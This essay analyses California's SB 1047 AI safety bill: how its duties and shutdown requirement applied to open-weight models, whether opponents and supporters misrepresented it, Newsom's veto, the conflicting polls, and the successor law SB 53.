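In the enrolled text, the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards extended to "covered model derivatives", and so did the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Some other duties, such as cybersecurity, extended only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". The safeguards duty and the release ban did not have that limit, so an open-weight developer had to consider what strangers would do with its model.

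A company that keeps its weights private can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but an open-weight developer loses these options on release. Brookings noted in 2024 that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. An open-weight developer would therefore have needed safeguards that survived tampering, or a model that was acceptably safe without any.

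As a result, the bill might have allowed a company to offer a model through a website but not to publish its weights. A16z's heading that SB 1047 "privileges closed-source models" fairly described this effect, but its supporting argument was weaker. The firm focused on a planned advisory committee for open-source AI, whose guidelines it said could only add to developers' burdens. Guidelines can also help developers by giving them evidence that their precautions were good enough.

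The California Chamber of Commerce argued, in a passage the privacy committee quoted, that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", not with a developer who could not foresee it. SB 1047 did not excuse that user. But a person who spreads a virus may be dead, unidentified or bankrupt by the time anyone could sue, and the developer may be the only one who could have prevented the harm. The Chamber's argument is stronger when a fine-tuner adds a dangerous ability the original model lacked.

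The August amendments gave developers some protection in such cases. They excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause the harm. For example, if criminals used an open-weight model only to translate the menus of a hacking tool they already had, the model's developer would not have been responsible for the attack. A broader exclusion covered harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. This exclusion offered less protection than it seems to, because any harm done with an altered copy depends in some way on the creation of the original.

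Whether the developer was answerable would therefore have depended largely on the word "materially". Suppose an attacker downloaded a model and trained it on unpublished virology data. The attacker would have added the dangerous knowledge to a model whose general reasoning ability came from the original developer. A court could have ruled either way on whether the developer's contribution was material.

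The developer also could not have used a license to make downloaders liable for its own violations. The enrolled text voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the model. A license could still have forbidden misuse.

### Can safeguards survive release?

Research since 2024 has made this problem somewhat easier without solving it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data so that their models never learned the material. These models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, 1,500 times the amount the privacy committee had thought enough to change a model's behavior. But the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt.

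A developer can also attack its own model before releasing it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in several years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI released the original model.

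OpenAI's experiment was similar to the testing for post-training modifications that SB 1047 required. It shows that an open-weight developer could have done such testing and still released its model, at least when the model was not at the frontier. It is weaker evidence about stronger models, or about what attackers might achieve with better methods several years after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still concluded that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove.

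### What tort law already required

Brookings argued that the bill's effect on open release mattered only where existing tort law did not already require similar care. The enrolled text left tort law in place by making the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws. Even without SB 1047, the victims of an attack could have sued an open-weight developer for negligence.

A16z replied that developers' existing liability was limited, because contracts govern most software use and often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court applied that rule to a borrower's claim against a bank. The argument has little bearing on the worst harms in the bill, because people killed by a biological weapon have no contract with the developer and their deaths are not economic losses. It is more relevant to cyberattacks.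 In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court refused to let local businesses recover purely economic losses from a gas leak, even though they had no contract with the gas company. Businesses that lost only income in a blackout caused by a cyberattack might also be unable to recover their losses.

It is harder to say whether a developer is liable for a crime that someone else commits with its model. California courts do not automatically excuse a defendant because another person directly caused the harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station had offered prizes to listeners who found a traveling disc jockey, and teenagers racing to reach him caused a fatal crash. The court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. Victims could make a similar argument against a developer that released a model knowing how easily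 people could turn it into a weapon. But the outcome is uncertain, because the station had encouraged a race, whereas an open-weight developer usually forbids the misuse.

Brookings was therefore right that SB 1047 did not create a developer's responsibility for foreseeable misuse of its model, but the bill only partly overlapped with negligence law. A negligence suit normally follows an injury, while the bill would have let the Attorney General ask a court to block an unlawful release before it happened. That power matters more for open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them once they are released.

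## Did the shutdown requirement reach open-weight models?

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but it has no way to stop a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. If "full shutdown" included downloaded copies, no developer could have published a covered model's weights and still met the requirement. Whether it did depended on the bill's definition, which the legislature changed three times.

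| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop | Did it include a copy on a stranger's computer? |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on computers in the possession of "a person" | Yes, read literally |
| June 5 | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, and with an exclusion for some licenses | No, unless the stranger rented a large cluster and the exclusion did not apply |
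| June 20 and July 3 | "Any" of these: training, "a covered model", derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Disputed |
| Enrolled | "All" of these: training, a covered model "controlled by a developer", derivatives "controlled by a developer" | No |

### From "a person" to a clause about licenses

The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company, and nearly every computer is in some person's possession. Read literally, the version the Senate passed in May therefore covered almost every copy of a model. The drafters may have meant only those with a duty to shut the model down, since the Legislature's June 5 text replaced "a person" with the two parties that had such a duty, the original developer and the operator of a computing cluster. But a reader in May could not have known that. CalChamber had objected in April that building shutdown capabilities into models would impede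 open source, and the May wording supported that objection. Brookings was wrong to write that the versions before June 20 had "unambiguously" required developer control.

The June 5 text left a smaller problem. Its definition still included a downloaded model that a stranger ran on a rented cluster, because the copy was on a cluster operator's machines. A second clause probably removed that copy by excluding models that users obtained under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and "not subject to separate negotiation between the parties". Most open-weight licenses fit this description, because anyone can get one by accepting standard terms. MultiState presented the clause as an answer to open-source supporters' worries.

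Many websites also offer everyone the same terms. A company that offered a closed model to anyone who clicked "I agree" could have argued that its model was excluded too, which would have left little of the shutdown requirement. Some open-weight licenses fit the exclusion only in part. Meta's license for its Llama models gave nearly everyone the same terms, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse.

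The Chamber of Commerce rightly called the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the clause even harder to follow by replacing "granted" with "created" in the bill's reference to a license not granted by the licensor. The committee dropped the clause and wrote the three-part definition that a16z and Wiener later disputed.

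### Two readings of the June 20 text

A16z argued that a developer would need to be able to shut down a covered model wherever it was, because the drafters had written "controlled by a developer" after derivatives on the list but not after "a covered model". Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate.

The ordinary meaning of "model" supports the reading that the requirement covers downloaded copies. People use the word for a set of weights rather than a particular file, much as an order to withdraw a novel from sale applies to every copy. A downloaded copy also seems to meet the bill's definition of a covered model, since its weights were produced by more than 10^26 training operations.

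Wiener did not give a textual argument for his reading, but there is a good one. The June 20 text defined a derivative to include "an unmodified copy of a covered model". Downloading a model makes a copy, so every downloaded model was a derivative. A full shutdown included derivatives only if a developer controlled them. On this reading, "a covered model" meant the original, which did not need a control condition because it normally stays with its developer.

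A16z's reading would also have made the condition on derivatives nearly pointless. The item after "a covered model" was limited to derivatives under a developer's control. If "a covered model" already included every unmodified copy, that limit could matter only for altered copies. Oddly, a developer would then have had to be able to stop a stranger's exact copy of its model but not one the stranger had changed.

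Other clauses followed the same pattern, such as the cybersecurity duty, which applied to "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". A developer cannot protect a file on a stranger's laptop from theft, so "the covered model" in that clause must have meant the copy the developer held.

The committee had also explained its purpose in its analysis, which stated that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control" and that the open-source community could "rest easy". The committee added that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself. Wiener accepted the amendments as "outlined in the analysis" at the June 18 hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. The analysis is much better evidence than a letter from the bill's author because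 it came from the committee that wrote the words, before the legislature adopted them.

Wiener's reading is clearly the stronger one, and a California court would probably have adopted it. But the text still allowed a16z's reading, because the two definitions overlapped and nothing in the bill stated that a copy stopped being a covered model once it counted as a derivative. A court that found the words "a covered model" clear might not have consulted the analysis. A company deciding whether to publish a model that had cost over $100 million would reasonably have wanted more certainty about how a court would rule.

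Neither side discussed the word "any". If a full shutdown meant stopping *any* of the three items, a developer could arguably have met the requirement just by being able to halt its training run. A court would probably have rejected this reading, because a shutdown that leaves the finished model running is hardly "full". Still, a16z's conclusion depended on reading "any" as "all", the word the drafters eventually used.

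### What each side claimed that summer

In his July 1 letter, Wiener wrote that the recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the requirement did not apply once a model left its developer's possession. He was probably right about the law, but the text was not crystal clear, because readers had to combine two definitions to reach that conclusion. He wrote that he believed the bill had "never" required developers to keep shutdown capabilities over derivatives outside their control. That may describe his intention, but it does not fit the literal wording of the May text.

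BillSponsor's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*, lists no new text between July 3 and August 19, so the disputed wording was still in the bill when a16z replied on August 2. The firm was entitled to point out the missing condition. But it went too far in stating as fact that the requirement covered all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not", without mentioning that the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The first paragraph of the bill's definition of a derivative covers unmodified copies, and the firm had quoted the second paragraph earlier in the same letter.

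Four days later, Fortune published Fei-Fei Li's op-ed, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill…* (2024). She wrote that every model over the threshold had to include a kill switch, and predicted that developers would hesitate to write code if they feared that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". Her statement about the kill switch presents a16z's reading as undisputed. The fear of deletion has much less support, because a full shutdown required a model to stop operating, not to be erased. The Attorney General could separately ask a court to order a model's deletion, but only against someone who had broken the law, which a programmer would not have done merely by downloading the model.

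Open weights were the safer choice for a programmer worried about a shutdown. A16z warned that businesses relying on a covered model might "suddenly lose access" if the state had it shut down. That was a fair point about customers who use a model through its developer's servers, though the Attorney General would have needed a court order. A business that had downloaded its own copy could have kept running it.

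Brookings judged Li's claim more leniently than the other three it examined because "a covered model" conflicted with the definition of derivatives. That was fair on the legal question, but Brookings also gave her a better argument than the one in her op-ed, namely that developers cannot control open models after release. If a16z's reading had been correct, the main danger would have been that companies would stop publishing their largest models, not that someone would delete the ones people had already downloaded.

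In his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that the requirement did not apply to open-source models outside the original developer's control. He prefaced this with "as I understand the latest version of the bill", a qualification that neither Wiener nor a16z had made.

Some of the criticism in circulation described an outdated version of the bill. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (August 19, 2024) quoted a statement by the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. According to the statement, the shutdown requirement applied to models above 10^26 operations "or similar performance". The legislature had removed the performance test on June 5. If the Alliance wrote its statement before then, its concern about shutdown was well founded, but readers in August had no way of knowing that the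 bill had changed.

The August amendments settled the main question by applying the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well, since nobody could plausibly have argued that a developer controlled a copy on a stranger's laptop. "Controlled" was still vague in some commercial arrangements. Microsoft, for instance, sold access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and it is not obvious which company controlled those copies. The June 5 text had dealt with part of this problem by including computers "remotely provided by agreement", but later texts dropped that phrase. The California Legislature's enrolled text also required developers to consider, before a shutdown, whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

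### A kill switch in every model?

A16z also claimed that in practice all models would need a kill switch. Developers had to be able to shut a model down before they began training it, and the firm thought it "impractical to know" then whether the model would be covered.

This would have been a good objection to the spring texts, under which coverage could depend on the finished model's performance. By August, coverage depended on the amount of computing and its cost, both of which a developer has to plan. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that estimate, a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. The enrolled text measured cost by cloud prices "at the start of training", so later price changes would not have mattered.

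A small company would have known that it was far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for fine-tuning, that many operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A startup with 1,000 such chips would have to run them for almost eight years. Only a developer near the threshold would have been unsure, for example one that planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then wanted to extend it. That developer could stop at the limit or prepare in advance to carry out a shutdown, which mostly means being able to turn off its own machines.

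The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. The comparison would be apt if developers had to put a remote switch into copies that they gave away. Such a switch would not have worked for long, because the weights are numbers and anyone who downloads them can choose what software to run them with. For a model on the developer's own servers, the danger is that an intruder might turn it off, which is a real security problem but one that companies running online services already have.

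### Would the bill have ended open-source AI?

The broader claim rested on more than the shutdown clause. Y Combinator had written in June that the kill switch and the safety evaluations together "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". According to Fortune (2024), a16z warned in an open letter about a week before Wiener's that the bill would "stifle open-source AI". The claim Wiener called false, that the bill "will effectively ban open source releases", was stronger than Y Combinator's, which said only "could".

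He also insisted that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development, and pointed to a new advisory council and a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division. These would have given open-source developers a say in how the state carried out the law, but would not have released them from any duty. In September, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he cited the amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". This answered the shutdown objection better, but the safeguards duty and the release ban had no such limit, and they could have kept a dangerous model's weights private even without a shutdown requirement.

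Even so, "ban" and Li's "devastate" were much too strong for the open-source community as a whole. As Wiener noted in July, no publicly released model had been trained with 10^26 operations, so people could have gone on sharing and altering every open model then available. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold. Her students could still have been harmed, because they study models that only large companies can afford to train. If Meta had decided that its next and largest model was too risky to publish under SB 1047, universities would have had to use weaker ones.

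## Did anyone distort the bill knowingly, and did it matter?

People act in bad faith when they make a false statement knowingly, or without caring whether it is true. The evidence on whether anyone did this in the SB 1047 dispute is mostly circumstantial, such as whether speakers repeated a claim after a public correction, had lawyers and the bill's text at hand, or softened their wording when challenged. All of this can have innocent explanations. For example, a speaker who softens a claim may have learned more about the bill.

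### Y Combinator and the May 20 letter

The Y Combinator statements that Wiener attacked on July 1 came before that letter, so they can't show that the firm ignored it. But he had already answered the jail claim publicly. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated May 20, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill's only criminal penalties were for perjury, which meant intentionally lying to the government, and that "No one gets convicted of perjury for honest mistakes." He added that some people were already making the "baseless" claim that the bill threatened prison. A month later, on June 21, Y Combinator nevertheless told the public that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse.

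Y Combinator's claim about prison is good evidence of carelessness but weak evidence of lying. The claim was likely to frighten the founders who read it, and the firm could easily have checked it. A short conversation with a criminal lawyer would have exposed the problem. Wiener also said that Y Combinator was among the first organizations he approached in 2023, and that he was still waiting for its detailed feedback. But the letter's drafters worked in a hurry, and nothing shows that they had read Wiener's May 20 letter. Even if they had, an opponent doesn't have to accept a bill author's word about the bill's legal effect.

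### The case against a16z

After the August amendments, the journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author argued in *Lies and deception* that a16z's campaign rested on "misleading claims and outright lies." They said two falsehoods dominated it.

One claim was that developers had to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any hazardous capability. According to Lovely, a16z made this claim when the bill already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, so the text contradicted it. The bill stopped using the term "hazardous capability" on June 20, which suggests the claim dates from the two weeks before. Wiener did not mention the claim in his July 1 letter, although in May he had written that developers did not have to reduce risk to zero.

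A16z made a different argument in its August 2 letter, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm quoted the definition of reasonable assurance and complained that it was vague. Either an honest firm that had found its mistake or a dishonest one that expected scrutiny would have made this change. Whether a16z kept making the old claim to the public would distinguish the two, but Lovely's article gives no dated example from after August 2.

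The other alleged falsehood was that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. Lovely relied on Wiener's statement that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down models outside their control. But the May text, read literally, did require this, and the June 20 text was ambiguous. A16z answered Wiener by arguing from the bill's wording, and repeating a claim after a correction is not bad faith if the speaker has reason to think the correction is wrong.

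Lovely also objected to a16z's statement that the bill lacked "serious collaboration" from AI developers, investors or researchers. He pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, a researcher who had developed some of the leading AI benchmarks, had helped craft the bill. What counts as "serious" is partly a matter of opinion, but the claim about researchers is hard to defend.

The most damaging evidence about a16z's candor concerns a different issue. In November 2023 the firm told President Biden in an open letter that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models reach their outputs, had been "resolved." Lovely reported that Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, later retracted the claim but still had it pinned to his Twitter timeline months afterward. If so, Casado knowingly left a false claim on display, which is a reason to trust him less but does not show what anyone at the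 firm believed about SB 1047.

Neither a16z nor Casado responded to Lovely's request for comment. In its August 2 letter, a16z had rejected Wiener's description of the firm as fearmongers. It said that it was raising "important, substantive concerns" and that it was "not misleading" to point out the bill's criminal liability "in good faith."

The letter is mixed evidence on whether a16z knowingly distorted the bill. The firm made a real concession when it acknowledged that perjury required purposeful conduct, but it also sharpened its claim about criminal liability. Wiener had quoted a16z as warning of liability for "model developers." In August the firm described its public concern, in quotation marks, as liability for "startups and their founders." It may have used both phrases earlier, but the second was more likely to alarm the people a16z invests in and was at least as misleading about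 who would face prosecution.

The letter's legal errors, such as its claim that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, also all made the bill look harsher. The firm's lawyers cited the bill by paragraph, so they had the text in front of them, yet they left out the provisions that weakened their case, which was careless at best. But they were writing to the bill's author, who could spot such errors more easily than anyone, so the letter was a poor place for a deliberate lie.

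A16z disclosed in the letter that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. This financial interest gave it a motive to exaggerate the bill's dangers, but also a reason to fear them sincerely. The evidence better supports a charge of carelessness with the facts than a charge of lying.

### From an op-ed to OpenAI's letter

Some of the claims gained authority as prominent people repeated them. Fei-Fei Li's op-ed appeared on August 6. The next day Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Wiener (2024) replied on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*.

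Lofgren complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener answered that California normally legislates on one issue at a time and that about 30 other AI bills were still moving through the legislature, including several on deepfakes. He also disputed her claims that the bill would drive companies away, that it was "moving quickly," and that its kill switch covered models a developer no longer possessed.

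On August 15, Lofgren and seven colleagues, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom. Lovely quoted their claim that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance "which does not yet exist" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Sunny Gandhi, whom Lovely described as a co-sponsor of the bill, called this "incorrect on two counts," because the guidance existed and the bill did not require companies to follow it.

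Gandhi was right about the requirement, but the members of Congress had not invented it. Their claim was eight weeks out of date. Under the California Legislature's June 5 text, a developer without an exemption had to "implement all covered guidance," which included relevant guidance from NIST. The June 20 rewrite, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required the developer only to "consider" applicable guidance.

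Whether the guidance existed depends on whether a draft counts. Wiener had told Lofgren four days earlier that NIST had published a detailed draft on the misuse of advanced models but no final version. Her group could fairly have written that no final guidance existed. Instead, it ignored the draft.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, then came out against the bill. Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* reports that both the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li's op-ed, and that Pelosi described Li as "California's top AI academic." OpenAI followed with its own letter of opposition. Lovely reported in his earlier article that this letter contained few arguments against the bill but cited the opposition of Pelosi and the other members of Congress.

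A newspaper reader might have counted Li, eight members of Congress, Pelosi and OpenAI as four independent judgments, although the later ones rested partly on the earlier ones. Wiener did answer Lofgren point by point, and Gary Marcus questioned Li's account of the kill switch, but Pelosi cited Li without correcting that account. According to Lovely, OpenAI relied more on other people's opposition than on the bill's clauses.

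*Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the talking points back one step further, to lobbying by a16z, but that link is the weakest. Li's op-ed did not disclose that a16z had invested in her startup. However, the California Chamber of Commerce had raised the shutdown objection in April, so Li could have heard it from many people or found it in the bill herself. The post also points out that Lofgren's daughter works on the legal team at Google, which opposed the bill. Readers deserved to know about such connections, but having them does not show that either woman disbelieved what she wrote.

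### The same test for the bill's supporters

In his July 1 letter, Wiener asked a16z and Y Combinator for a debate "rooted in fact," but he plainly misstated how the state would enforce the bill. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate a covered model or mitigate catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs."

LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, lists no amendments between June 20 and July 3, so the June 20 text was in force when he wrote. The June 5 version had let the Attorney General sue anyone who was violating the bill's safety chapter, and gave a court three main kinds of remedy:

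- an injunction or similar order, available after death, injury, property damage or theft, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety
- other relief, such as damages for people who had been harmed and an order to shut the model down
- a civil penalty, with the same percentage caps as in the final bill

The condition about harm or an imminent threat appeared only in the paragraph on injunctions. The privacy committee's summary of the June 20 rewrite also applied the condition to damages and shutdown orders, but listed the civil penalty separately, without that condition. A company that trained a $100 million model in 2026 without a safety protocol could therefore have faced a penalty of up to $10 million even if nothing had gone wrong. The Attorney General could also have acted on an imminent threat, or after a harm far smaller than a catastrophe.

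Brookings agreed that, until the August amendments, the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. It called the removal of this power the most significant amendment to the bill. That slightly overstated the change, because the final text still allowed an injunction before any harm. But Brookings, unlike Wiener, was right about the July text.

Wiener had every opportunity to know this, since he wrote the bill, accepted the committee's amendments at the June 18 hearing, and had described enforcement more accurately in his May 20 letter. He wrote there that the Attorney General could seek damages after a catastrophe, but could also seek civil penalties and stop a release that posed an imminent threat. The July sentence looks like a careless summary of that passage that mentioned only damages. He had already published the fuller account under his own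 name, so he probably was not trying to hide it. Still, someone who read only the July letter would have badly underestimated the state's powers. A16z's August 2 reply listed the penalties and called them "massive," but did not point out that "if and only if" was false.

Wiener also repeated disputed claims without answering the objections to them. In his August 11 letter to Lofgren, he said the bill was "clear" on shutdown and that doing business in California was what triggered its duties. A16z had disputed both points nine days earlier, citing the bill's wording. His reading of the shutdown clause was the better one, but a committee approved an amendment to clarify the clause four days after he called the bill clear.

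Wiener's May 20 letter had a similar problem. He assured open-source developers that the shutdown requirement applied only to models in the original developer's possession, and said his team had "deliberately crafted" it that way. The bill's text at the time had no such limit if read literally. Wiener was probably describing what he had meant the bill to do, but readers could reasonably have thought he was describing what it said.

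In August, opponents accused another supporter, the Center for AI Safety, of deception. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI* complained that the center had advertised the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division" when the legislature had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. The charge was mostly wrong. The board had been in the bill alongside the division since June 20, and the August amendments did remove the division. But they gave the division's power to revise the compute thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, subject to the board's approval. The headline was therefore true, but it could have left readers thinking that the state's regulatory role had disappeared as well.

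### Which amendments answered false claims?

Brookings may be right that misconceptions drove some of the amendments, but most of the changes also answered a better argument.

| Change | Complaint | Was the complaint sound? |
|---|---|---|
| June 5: $100 million minimum and a limit on derivatives | The bill could burden small developers and make companies answer for unlimited changes by others | Yes |
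| August: perjury penalty removed | Developers could go to jail for honest mistakes; officers would become too cautious | The first part was false, the second a reasonable prediction |
| August: "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Developers had to guarantee safety; the standard was poorly defined | The first part was false, the second fair |
| August: shutdown limited to models a developer controls | The kill switch reached published models | It relied on the weaker reading of an ambiguous text |
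| August: main penalty requires harm or an imminent threat | The state should not penalize companies before any harm | A disagreement about policy |

Wiener treated the concerns behind the June 5 changes as legitimate at the time. In his May 20 letter he acknowledged "good faith concerns" about smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering new definitions of covered and derivative models.

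The last change in the table probably weakened the bill most, and Brookings attributed it to a request from Anthropic. Anthropic could want this change without misreading the bill, because the earlier text allowed penalties before any harm. The false claims may have added to the general pressure for amendments, but this change had a different source.

The votes are also hard to interpret. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, although the bill had become weaker. The campaign against it may have caused that shift, but the bill still passed both houses comfortably.

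### The reasons in the veto message

As Foley noted, Newsom's veto message focused on which models the bill covered. Newsom argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted regulation to be based on more empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

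None of these reasons depends on the claims about jail, guaranteed safety or the kill switch. The bill did select models by compute and cost, regardless of where a company would use them. Newsom's complaint was also almost the opposite of a16z's warning that the bill would reach too many small developers.

Newsom was less fair in one sentence of the message, where he wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. The duties did apply to a covered model whatever its use, but they concerned only critical harm. A company that used such a model to sort customer emails would not have needed a separate safety assessment for the sorting.

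His main objection resembled one that Wiener had taken seriously. Y Combinator had argued in June that a threshold of 10^26 operations might not capture the capabilities or risks of future models. Wiener called several of the firm's other claims false in a letter, but he wrote of this one, "I can understand this concern." It is an odd reason for a veto, however, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state should add protections against small models rather than reject those against large ones.

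Newsom may have vetoed the bill for reasons other than those he stated. Lovely reported that a16z had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a board of advisers on AI and named Li first. In the *Fortune* article *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) wrote that the firm had waged a "winning crusade" against the bill. This suggests that the bill's opponents had influence with Newsom, but it does not show that a false claim persuaded him. He could have dismissed every misrepresentation and still worried about opposition from Pelosi and the technology industry.

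### What voters thought depended on the description

Two polls in the summer of 2024 gave opposite impressions of public opinion. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found that 28 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger AI regulation, reported 59 percent support and 20 percent opposition in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*.

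Rosenblatt's question was heavily slanted. The wording described a new state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed," and small startups that might pay tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats." It then raised the possibility that companies and jobs would leave California, but did not mention safety testing or any danger the bill was meant to prevent. The American Prospect reprinted the wording and said the pollster had not commented by publication.

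The bill gave bureaucrats no general power to issue such orders, and the large fines applied only to covered models, which few small startups could afford to train. The preceding question had also primed people with the suggestion that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs within five years to California, which had about 18 million jobs at the time.

AIPI's wording was better but not neutral. A July question from AIPI (2024) gave arguments from both sides, but had the opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering," which may have made the opponents sound unreasonable. In AIPI's later poll, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, 65 percent supported the bill as then written and 25 percent opposed it.

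The best evidence comes from a September poll that both sides helped to write. After criticism of its earlier surveys, AIPI drafted the questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill and a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the main question in full. The question listed the bill's main requirements, then the opponents' concern about open-source AI and concentrated power, then the supporters' concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

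| | Rosenblatt | AIPI and Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | August 9–12 | September 13–14 |
| Likely California voters | 1,005 | 1,018 |
| Margin of error | ±3.1 points | ±3.5 points |
| Support the bill | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose the bill | 46% | 25% |

Opponents led by 18 points in the first poll and supporters by 37 in the second. The August amendments came between the two polls, and different firms may have reached different kinds of people, but those differences are unlikely to explain a swing of 55 points in a month. Most voters probably knew little about SB 1047 and were reacting to the description they were given, so an inaccurate description could have changed many minds.

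Poll results on federal regulation also depended on the wording. Rosenblatt found that voters preferred federal to state policy on safe AI development by 51 percent to 25. When AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead and 34 percent thought only the federal government should regulate AI.

Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported even stronger support, among registered voters nationwide. But the organization co-sponsored the bill and commissioned the poll, so the result deserves less weight than the answers to the question Ball helped write.

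Support in the joint poll was not very firm. When AIPI and Ball named prominent people and groups on each side and summarized their arguments, only 48 percent sided with the supporters, while 33 percent sided with the critics and 19 percent were unsure. The named critics included Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Even so, supporters led by 15 points about two weeks before the veto. If misrepresentation helped defeat the bill, it probably did so through politicians and others with influence over Newsom, because it had not turned most voters against the bill.

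## How did later laws word the same duties?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li, whose op-ed had helped rally opposition to the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Wiener then based a narrower bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on their report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on condition that the legislature amend it. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

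### What the working group contributed

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June and took no position on any particular bill. It called its approach "trust but verify," meaning that companies would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would be able to check.

The group wanted legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. SB 1047's drafters had tried to express this with "significantly more difficult" and later with "materially enabled". SB 53 excludes information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This wording handles scattered virology papers well, because a pile of papers is not similar in form to a finished set of instructions.

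Legislators followed the group's other advice only in part. They adopted incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. The group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build powerful models, and it had given the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The group had also stressed independent evaluation, but the legislature dropped mandatory audits shortly before the final vote.

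### From a legal standard to a company's own plan

California's SB 53, as enacted, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

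SB 1047 also required a published safety protocol, but it held the developer to an outside standard, reasonable care, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Suppose a company's plan calls only for in-house testing for biological risks, and the company carries out the plan. The Attorney General could have argued under SB 1047 that a careful developer would have brought in outside experts, whereas the company would have met its duty under SB 53 to follow its own plan.

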